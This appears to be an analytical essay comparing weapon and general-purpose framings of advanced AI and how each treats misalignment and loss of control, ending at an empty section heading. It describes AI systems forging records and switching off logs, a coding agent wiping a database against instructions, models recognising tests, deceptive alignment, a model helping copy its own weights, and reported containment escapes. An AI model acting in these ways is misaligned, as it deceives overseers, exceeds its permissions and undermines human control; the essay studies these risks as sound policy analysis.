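# How weapon and general-purpose framings of AI treat misalignment risk

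## The two framings and what is meant by misalignment

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differs from the technologies governments already know how to handle, so officials, military strategists and scholars describe it by analogy. Each analogy implies a framing, or a view of what kind of thing AI is, that determines which risks people count and which policies seem sensible. Two framings are common. In the weapon framing, advanced AI is above all a source of decisive military power for the state that owns it. In the general-purpose framing, it is a broad technology, like electricity, whose effects come through gradual adoption across the economy. Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy.

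A warhead or a power station can fail or be misused, but an AI system might also pursue aims that its builder did not intend, and people might be unable to stop it. Some writers therefore hold that sufficiently advanced AI threatens the state or company that builds it as much as its rivals. This view amounts to a third framing, in which AI is a danger to its builder.

### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

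Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The term has no official definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays commissioned by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors did not impose a definition, but most contributors described AGI in similar terms, as a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. Autonomy matters most for questions of control, because a system that acts by itself can do damage before anybody checks its work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

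Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. "Aims" here means patterns in what a system does and implies nothing about consciousness. Misalignment can happen because developers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust a vast number of internal connections until the system's outputs score well, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour will result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can happen. One is goal misspecification, in which training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. The other is goal misgeneralisation,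 in which the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Misalignment differs from both unreliability and misuse. Suppose a small firm hands its accounts to an AI system. If the system misreads an invoice and enters 15,000 instead of 1,500, it is unreliable, and an owner who notices the mistake can correct it. If the owner tells the system to hide income from the tax office and it does so flawlessly, that is misuse, meaning harm done by a person who directs an AI system that obeys. But suppose the system earned good marks in training whenever the books balanced, and it now invents entries to balance them. It forges receipts when the accountant asks questions and switches off the log that would expose the fraud. This is misalignment,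 because nobody asked the system to do any of it. Greater skill at bookkeeping would prevent the misread invoices, and tax law may deter a dishonest owner. Neither would stop the system from inventing entries, and greater skill would make its forged receipts more convincing.

Real cases are often milder and harder to classify. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the chatbot as misaligned because no one intended this output, but leaves open whether such episodes are early signs of anything worse.

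### Definitions of loss of control

Misalignment becomes a problem for national strategy when people cannot correct it. This is usually called loss of control, though published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be before the term applies.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control broadly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a real accident to show how much the wording matters. A coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The accident fits the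 European definition because the users had plainly failed to direct the system reliably, but it falls outside the stricter one because they easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by its outcomes instead of setting a single threshold. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three degrees. "Deviation" causes less than roughly $1.4 billion in harm, a threshold adapted from a US assessment of national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction, which was the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios. They acknowledge that money is a rough proxy. Because they use the same estimate for a scenario's severity and its persistence, the scale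 cannot distinguish a brief, ruinous accident from a slow one that nobody can halt.

Definitions of loss of control also differ over how it happens and how fast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It explicitly includes both AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them and people passively ceding control. It adds that the change could be gradual, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recognises the passive route, but its chapter on loss of control covers only the active one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual emergence as the most likely course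 and sets out a scale of levels, the highest of which is the point at which corrective measures no longer work.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further than any of these. They complain that the literature seldom explains what control is, and define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, even if no AI system gains any, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach. The definition is useful for tracing how things go wrong, but it is too broad for a dispute about whether a state can survive its own technology, since Chin and colleagues themselves say the potential for such losses has long existed.

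Here, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, and that recovery is impossible or extremely costly, the threshold used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The loss may be sudden or gradual. The wiped database does not qualify, but it could serve as a warning shot, a limited AI accident that shows a larger one is possible. This strict definition leaves few events to count. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann judged that AI capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, although evidence for each of the component abilities was growing.

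### Where the two framings come from

The weapon framing grew out of a comparison with the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and argued over whether to keep their research secret. Writers justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs and have civilian and military uses, that the nuclear case is the obvious precedent for harm on a global scale, and that the rivalry between the United States and China recalls the Cold War. Policy proposals have followed the analogy closely. They include an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and controls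 on advanced computer chips modelled on controls on uranium and plutonium.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a prominent example of the weapon framing. It recommends viewing AI through "a national security lens" and takes nuclear deterrence as a model. It compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, objects that it does not explain precisely how such dominance would play out. Mitre (2025) raised a similar idea before a United States Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones, and warned that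 AGI might suddenly yield a "decisive wonder weapon". In this framing, states seek a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. If several states seek it, they may race, each speeding up development for fear that another will finish first.

Some people who draw on nuclear history do not think AI is a weapon. Hatz found that scholars in this literature tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy. She still defends the nuclear analogy because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, and because people can learn even from nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

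The general-purpose framing comes from economic history. Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for a small class of inventions, including the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) defines it as a technology that keeps improving over a long period, spreads into a wide range of uses, and needs changes in surrounding technologies to deliver its full benefits. Electricity is the standard example. The electric dynamo dates from 1866 and the transformer from 1886, yet electrification took decades, partly because factories needed new machine tools before each machine could have its own motor. Aircraft kept improving and worked well with other inventions, but Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft engines because their range of uses was too narrow.

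Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, built a theory of national power on this history in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, the book's central claim is that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands to the slow spread of iron machine-making and mechanisation throughout its economy.

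The same reasoning extends to armies. Ding and Dafoe point out that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit electrification as Britain did. It did keep pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. If AI resembles electricity, a state gains less from reaching a breakthrough first than from having the engineers, firms and infrastructure to use it widely. Dumbacher (2025) makes a different but compatible argument in *The Path of Most Resistance*. She classes AGI as information technology, which has military effect only when someone connects it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a pipeline.

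### Power and obedience

The dispute between these framings is mostly about how much power AI will give, to whom and how fast. Whether the AI will do what its owner intends is a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two as capability and propensity, since a system may have either the ability or the inclination to undermine human control without having the other. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's views, also lists "wonder weapons" and "artificial entities with agency" as separate problems. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

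| | The system does what its owner intends | The system pursues aims its owner did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| **Power that builds up slowly across the economy** | General-purpose framing | Misaligned systems that people can still correct |
| **Power that is decisive for whoever has it** | Weapon framing | Danger-to-builder framing |

The left-hand column includes all misuse, from the tax fraud to a terrorist using an obedient system to help design a pathogen, so cases in it can still be dangerous.

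The table simplifies each framing. Its top row describes only how power arrives, not how large it finally becomes, because Ding and Dafoe think AI could plausibly matter as much as electricity did. The general-purpose framing requires only that people can repair AI's failures as it spreads, not that AI always obeys. The weapon framing is on the left because a decisive advantage is worth little to a state that cannot direct the AI providing it, yet *Superintelligence Strategy* names loss of control as a risk alongside rival states and terrorists. The danger-to-builder framing requires only a substantial chance that a powerful system would disobey, if the loss would be permanent.

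Power and obedience may also be less independent than a grid suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early evidence indicates that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that training rewards by mistake. Leading models also regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes obedience harder to measure as it becomes more important. If that pattern holds, a developer that moves down the table by building more powerful systems may also move right, towards less obedient ones, without noticing.

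The table leaves out circumstances, which also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A misaligned AI bookkeeper with no access to the bank account can falsify the ledger but cannot move the money. A misaligned system could do far more harm if an army connected it to its weapons or a country ran its power grid on it.

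## How the weapon framing handles control

The weapon framing holds that advanced AI will give decisive military power to the first state that builds it, so a state should build it before its rivals do. Some critics dispute that AI would give such power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He says a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear forces would be hugely complex and impossible to test under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomisation and systems kept off any network.

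The claim that the first builder holds the power also requires both that the state can keep the weapon from everyone else and that the weapon will do what the state wants. The second condition usually goes unstated for a bomb because it is met almost automatically. An AI system might be misaligned, so the argument needs an explicit premise that the system will obey.

Advocates of building first may leave out the premise that the first builder can control what it builds. They may also make it a condition, saying that the first builder gains a decisive advantage if it can control its AI. That is accurate, but it changes the advice, because a state must then estimate whether it will be able to control the AI before it can decide whether to hurry. Or they may argue that a state far enough ahead has time to slow down and work on control before anyone catches up.

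### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in 2024 after a year of alignment research at OpenAI. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he contrasts superintelligence with technologies such as stealth and hypersonic missiles, where a state can fall behind and compensate elsewhere. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even allow the leader to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

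In this part of the argument, Aschenbrenner assumes that AI systems will obey, most obviously when he describes a dictator who wins the race and commands robotic soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient". Yet in the preceding chapter, *Superalignment*, he writes that nobody knows how to control systems much smarter than people. Unless someone finds out, he sees "no particular reason to expect" such systems to keep obeying. A dictator who won by cutting corners on safety might therefore have no obedient army. Aschenbrenner could reply that he expects somebody to solve the problem, after which the robots would obey. But permanent tyranny and loss of control are then alternative outcomes, and readers need to know how likely each is before deciding how much the threat of tyranny justifies.

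The alignment chapter is much more cautious than the argument about military power. Aschenbrenner explains that training on human ratings stops working when people can no longer judge the work. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a human rater cannot tell whether the code contains a security flaw, so training cannot penalise the flaw. He also warns that a system trained to make money might learn to commit fraud because it is sometimes profitable.

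He nevertheless thinks the problem is solvable. His plan is to align systems somewhat more capable than people, then use millions of copies of them to work out how to align their successors. AI assistants would help people check the early systems. He also hopes that good behaviour on tasks people can judge will carry over to tasks they cannot. In a test of that idea at OpenAI, he and his colleagues had a small model supervise a larger one, which closed part of the gap in ability between them. In case alignment fails, he wants the most capable systems to run on computers cut off from outside networks, with other models monitoring them. He admits that a true superintelligence could probably get around most such defences.

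Aschenbrenner worries that AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, which would leave little time to find and fix failures. The leading state might need to pause for six months during that transition, or divert much of its computing power to alignment research. He therefore thinks a lead is necessary for safety. A state that is two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a state that is two months ahead would end up four months behind, and he thinks even a few months could be decisive.

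Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see what they could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Arms control worked better in the 1980s, he argues, because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win the race to AGI. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation.

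Using a lead to buy time is the most serious way to deal with obedience, because it gives a state something to do about the problem. But the state must know how far ahead it is, and Kreps warns that states may spend a long period unsure of what their rivals can do. It must also have some idea how long alignment will take. A two-year lead is valuable if six months is enough, but if alignment takes 20 years, no plausible lead is long enough and racing only brings the danger closer. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, an essay written in reply to Aschenbrenner, identifies the difficulty of alignment as a central crux. The essay agrees with him that everyone loses if developers push ahead without solving alignment, but is less hopeful that his plan would prevent this.

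Finally, the leader must be willing to stop. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

### RAND's wonder weapons and artificial entities

Mitre's Senate testimony, based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd for RAND in February 2025, avoids some of these difficulties by dividing the dangers of AGI into five problems. One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Another is a systemic shift in the balance of power. Mitre notes that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it, which counts against the idea that the first builder wins. AGI might also help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, and the race to build it might cause instability. The last problem is that AGI might become an "artificial entity", independent enough to count as an actor on the world stage. Mitre raises the control problem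 here, saying that the system's objectives might give it a reason to resist being turned off.

Mitre lists wonder weapons and artificial entities separately, but his examples of them are very similar. His wonder weapon is a capability so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that the enemy cannot retaliate. His artificial entity is an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its confinement and operates across cyberspace.

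A wonder weapon that could disable all of an enemy's networks at once would probably have to work inside them faster than any operator could follow, without waiting for approval at each step. It would also need to stay hidden and survive attempts to remove it. These abilities would make it hard for the army that fielded it to recall. If such a system were misaligned, it would be both the wonder weapon and the artificial entity, and the army would already have given it access to military networks.

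Mitre never says in his testimony that a danger can belong under only one heading, and NSI's summary of his views includes his warning that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. But that warning is about conflicts between policies, and he does not discuss whether two entries could describe the same machine. This gap matters because he recommends using the list to judge whether the US National Defense Strategy has dealt with AGI. A strategy could address both entries with a crash programme to build the cyber weapon and a separate programme to contain rogue AI, without anyone asking whether the first programme was building what the second would have to contain.

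RAND has also studied loss of control directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a government response.

### Custody and obedience

Armed forces know a great deal about controlling weapons, but mostly about controlling who can get and use them. Guards and vaults protect a weapon from theft, while codes and a chain of command prevent unauthorised use. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes similar arrangements for superintelligence, "analogous to the nuclear chain of command", so that no single person or group could use it unchecked. This would address real dangers, including theft and a coup by whoever runs the project. But all of these measures restrain people, and they rely on the weapon carrying out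 authorised orders.

An AI agent may not carry out an attack in the way the people who authorised it intended. Suppose two officers must both turn a key before an AI system can attack an enemy's air-defence network. The keys establish who authorised the attack and when, but the officers authorise only a goal, and the system selects the steps. It could spread from the air-defence network to a hospital on the same servers, report falsely on what it has done, or continue after an officer recalls it.

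Theft is also different because an AI model, unlike a warhead, might help steal itself. A model consists of numbers, called weights, that encode what it has learned, and anyone with access can copy them. That could be a spy, or the model itself if it had the access and the skill. Security designed only to keep outsiders out might miss copying by the model.

Some custody measures guard against both theft by spies and escape by the model. Aschenbrenner wants several people to approve any transfer of a model's weights, partly because the model might trick or persuade a single employee into helping it escape. Cutting a computer off from outside networks also hinders both threats. But isolation conflicts with military use, since a cyber weapon is useless if it never connects to a network. Aschenbrenner suggests keeping superintelligent systems in isolated laboratories and sending only the simpler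 weapons they design into the field. The army would then have ordinary weapons, which custody measures can control, provided somebody could check the designs for hidden flaws. But he expects that military pressure would force states to deploy the systems themselves fairly quickly.

### American policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and ordered seven flagship projects, including one to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

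The strategy addresses alignment in a single sentence. Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment or say how imperfect it could be. He may well be right about many office tasks, where someone can correct the mistakes, but he made no exception for failures that nobody can correct, where his claim would be much harder to defend. The measures of success he ordered include speed of deployment, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of a model's answers. None of them directly tests whether a system stays within its operators' intentions, although the strategy's classified annexes may go further.

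The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It wants to run language models and AI agents aboard warships even when an enemy has jammed or cut communications. Only people on board could then notice that a system was misbehaving and stop it. Across the military, daily users of the department's main AI platform grew from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026.

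Hegseth's strategy also required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one.

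Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported that the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude. It also reported that a judge in California had ruled for Anthropic in a separate case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed warnings of human extinction as a "doom loop" and said the military needed to use AI "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's red lines resemble Anthropic's but rely on contractual and technical safeguards.

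The dispute was about authorisation, specifically whether a supplier may forbid some of what its customer wants to do. A lawful purpose is the purpose of the person who gives the order. Even if a military lawyer confirms that the order is legal, the system may still do something else. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare comes closer to controlling an agent, because it keeps a person in a position to intervene. But the ban restricts what the customer does with Claude, and it cannot make Claude more obedient in the uses it still permits.

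Export policy also concerns who has access. In June 2026 the US government issued an export directive on Anthropic's models. The government now treats the most capable models as strategic assets, according to The Decoder, and at first prevented Anthropic from releasing its Fable 5 model to the public. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, suggested that Washington feared foreigners would remove the model's safeguards and obtain advanced hacking abilities, and he accused the United States of seeking an "absolute monopoly". Zhou runs a business in a rival country and was guessing at American motives, but his reading fits the weapon framing. Keeping a model from foreign rivals may preserve an American lead, but it doesn't change how the model behaves for the Americans who use it.

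### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 news outlets reported that the US military's use of AI had nearly caused a war with China. According to the original CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), during the war with Iran that spring an intelligence report circulated across the military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

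According to CNN's sources, as summarised in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026), an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report. The sources said troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and discovered the error.

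CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or operations. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while Ornedo attributes it to the chatbot. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is a judgement, because the forces were preparing to board a ship and nobody can know how China would have responded.

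On the reported facts, the incident was a tool error made worse by poor human checking, not misalignment. The analyst wanted to know what was on the ship, the chatbot gave a wrong answer, and nothing in the reports suggests that it was pursuing another goal or resisted correction. The system's records could change this assessment, since training can reward answers that convince people whether or not they are true.

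The incident still has some bearing on control. No report suggests that anyone stole the system or used it for an unlawful purpose, so the rules on custody and authorisation would not have prevented the error. A second look prevented the boarding. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The reports do not show that Hegseth's strategy caused the mistake, but pressure to act faster would leave less time to catch similar errors.

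### The case for staying ahead

A defender of the weapon framing can accept that obedience is uncertain and still want to build first. If a rival will build the same system anyway, a state that holds back leaves the danger in place and lets the rival, who may be less careful, make the decisions about testing, deployment and when to stop. A state that has fallen behind cannot slow the leader down or set the terms of an agreement. Aschenbrenner points out that the United States used its nuclear position to offer other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on the spread of weapons. He regards American leadership as the only realistic route to similar rules for superintelligence.

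The best argument for the weapon framing is that custody of models matters for safety. A rival that steals an American model also eliminates the American lead, and with it any time the lead could have provided for alignment research.

The argument for staying ahead assumes that the rival will continue whatever the leader does, which depends on how each side sees the payoffs. It also assumes that the leader will be more careful than the rival, and competition makes that harder. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. In Aschenbrenner's plan, being ahead helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead when a system looks unsafe. Hegseth's strategy seeks the lead but treats delay as the greater risk. The Pentagon mostly buys its advanced models from private companies, so those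 companies would be the first to decide whether to pause. It has told its suppliers that it wants each new model within 30 days of release.

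## How the general-purpose framing handles catastrophic misalignment

The general-purpose framing assumes that most organisations will adopt AI far more slowly than the Pentagon intends to, and its answer to misalignment relies heavily on that delay. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count technologies as major as electricity and the internet as "normal". In calling AI normal, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and exclude military AI from their analysis.

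Others who see AI as ordinary technology say much less about misalignment. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI close to zero and says the real security problems lie in "normal organizations and politics". Dumbacher mentions models that scheme, but only as a difficulty for the people who test military systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Narayanan concludes about catastrophic risks in general, in World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that "We have work to do but we're on track."

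### Slow adoption as a series of tests

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but turning them into products takes time, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. They think benefits and risks both arise mainly "from AI deployment rather than from development", so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not lead to a sudden increase in danger.

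They expect the longest delays where errors have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years because developers had to show that each trial was safe before attempting a larger one.

The delay before organisations trust AI systems with important decisions gives people time to find misaligned ones. Suppose a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

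The argument works well against a system that misunderstands instructions, because the fault appears when little is at stake. It works less well against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers already test for it, better AI makes it easier to detect, and defenders can examine a model's internals. They may be right, but the protection then comes from the detection methods, because a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low gains more access with each successful trial without revealing the fault. Leading models can recognise tests, which makes this concern harder to dismiss.

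One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows the limits of testing. The medical software company Epic developed a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would not be available in time for an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are cautious, but the faulty tool still reached patients. Researchers could study its errors afterwards because the tool could not hide them.

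The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", disputes that adoption is slow. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its reply, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Neither figure is strong evidence of how much control people give AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still writes the prescription, while an agent with an administrator's password could do great damage in ten minutes.

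*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the two authors also wrote for the Knight Institute, narrowed what slow adoption is supposed to explain when it appeared in May 2026. They write that slow adoption supports their view of the labour market, but that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The essay barely discusses misalignment, but the same exception must apply to an AI system that attacks on its own.

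### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control in two steps. First, AI systems gain power, meaning the ability to change their environment, as they become more capable. Then they use that power against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will become powerful, so they try to align those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

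Proponents of the general-purpose framing propose methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can examine a system before and during use, monitors can alert a person when it behaves oddly, and circuit breakers can stop it automatically. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. An AI bookkeeper could read invoices but not send payments or switch off its own log. Proponents do not want a person to approve every action, because the approver would soon start approving actions without checking them, or a competitor would drop the requirement.

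Separating capability from power is useful because people can limit a system's access without solving alignment. But the method assumes that people decide how much access the system has. A model that is good at finding security flaws can obtain access that nobody gave it, so its capability becomes a source of power.

How often this would happen depends partly on how far AI can surpass its human supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI would find it hard to outguess or manipulate its supervisors. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that such predictions have already proved false or soon will. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI performance should stop at the human level.

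The group agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they buy time. For more capable systems, it prefers to compare the problem to espionage. Good passwords stop ordinary hackers, but an intelligence agency must also check that its own staff are not working for the enemy. The analogy assumes that AI will become hostile and extremely capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. But it shows where their method would fail, because an insider already has some of the access that least privilege is meant to limit.

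### Harm before release

A developer can use a new model before any customer does, without waiting for a hospital to approve the purchase or an employer to retrain its staff. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside AI laboratories, which face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can still maintain that risks come from deployment, because running a model inside a laboratory is a kind of deployment, but they cannot assume that this kind will be slow.

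In April 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra pressed Narayanan on the possibility that companies might use AI almost entirely to speed up AI research, so that the outside world would see few effects until very late. Narayanan thought this unlikely because systems have to learn many skills through real use. He predicted that the effect on everyone else would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

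Cotra then asked Narayanan to imagine that he had full access to a company's records and found that AI systems were rapidly gaining authority, acting as team leaders and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He also supported transparency rules that would let outsiders find out whether this was happening. This is a fair test of his position, but outsiders cannot run it unless companies disclose how they use their own systems.

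The conversation was mostly about how quickly progress inside a laboratory would affect the world, but a misaligned system could also do harm directly from the laboratory. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI models did so in July 2026, when they broke into another AI company during an internal test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that all the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that summer happened during evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial deployment. This counts against the argument from slow adoption, because the harm did not depend on any customer adopting the systems, though it may reassure companies that buy AI products.

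Slow adoption cannot prevent harm that begins before adoption does, though AI's economic effects may still be gradual and no one lost control in the strict sense. At most, slow adoption limits what an escaped system can reach, because AI will control fewer power grids and banks. But many of these are already online, and a capable hacker can attack them even if they do not run on AI.

Narayanan had a better answer to the risk of laboratory escape than slow adoption. He told Cotra that safety should not rely on escape being difficult, and that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself. He argued that if weaker models spread first, society can develop an "immune system" before stronger ones arrive. This argument allows for escape from a laboratory, but relies on defences outside the laboratory to deal with it.

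In August 2026, after the first incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* on their site, AI as Normal Technology. They and their collaborators had given AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access to work on the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had abandoned promising ideas because of poor data and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that progress on narrow, easily checked tasks would probably not lead to explosive improvement in AI.

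They acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers knew AI had written them. Agents have also improved since then. Even if the result holds, it only makes a sudden leap in capability less likely, and a model can break into a company without being able to do original research. The essay does not discuss the July incidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their main essays, *At a glance*, listed nothing devoted to those incidents as of 3 September.

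### Resilience or restriction

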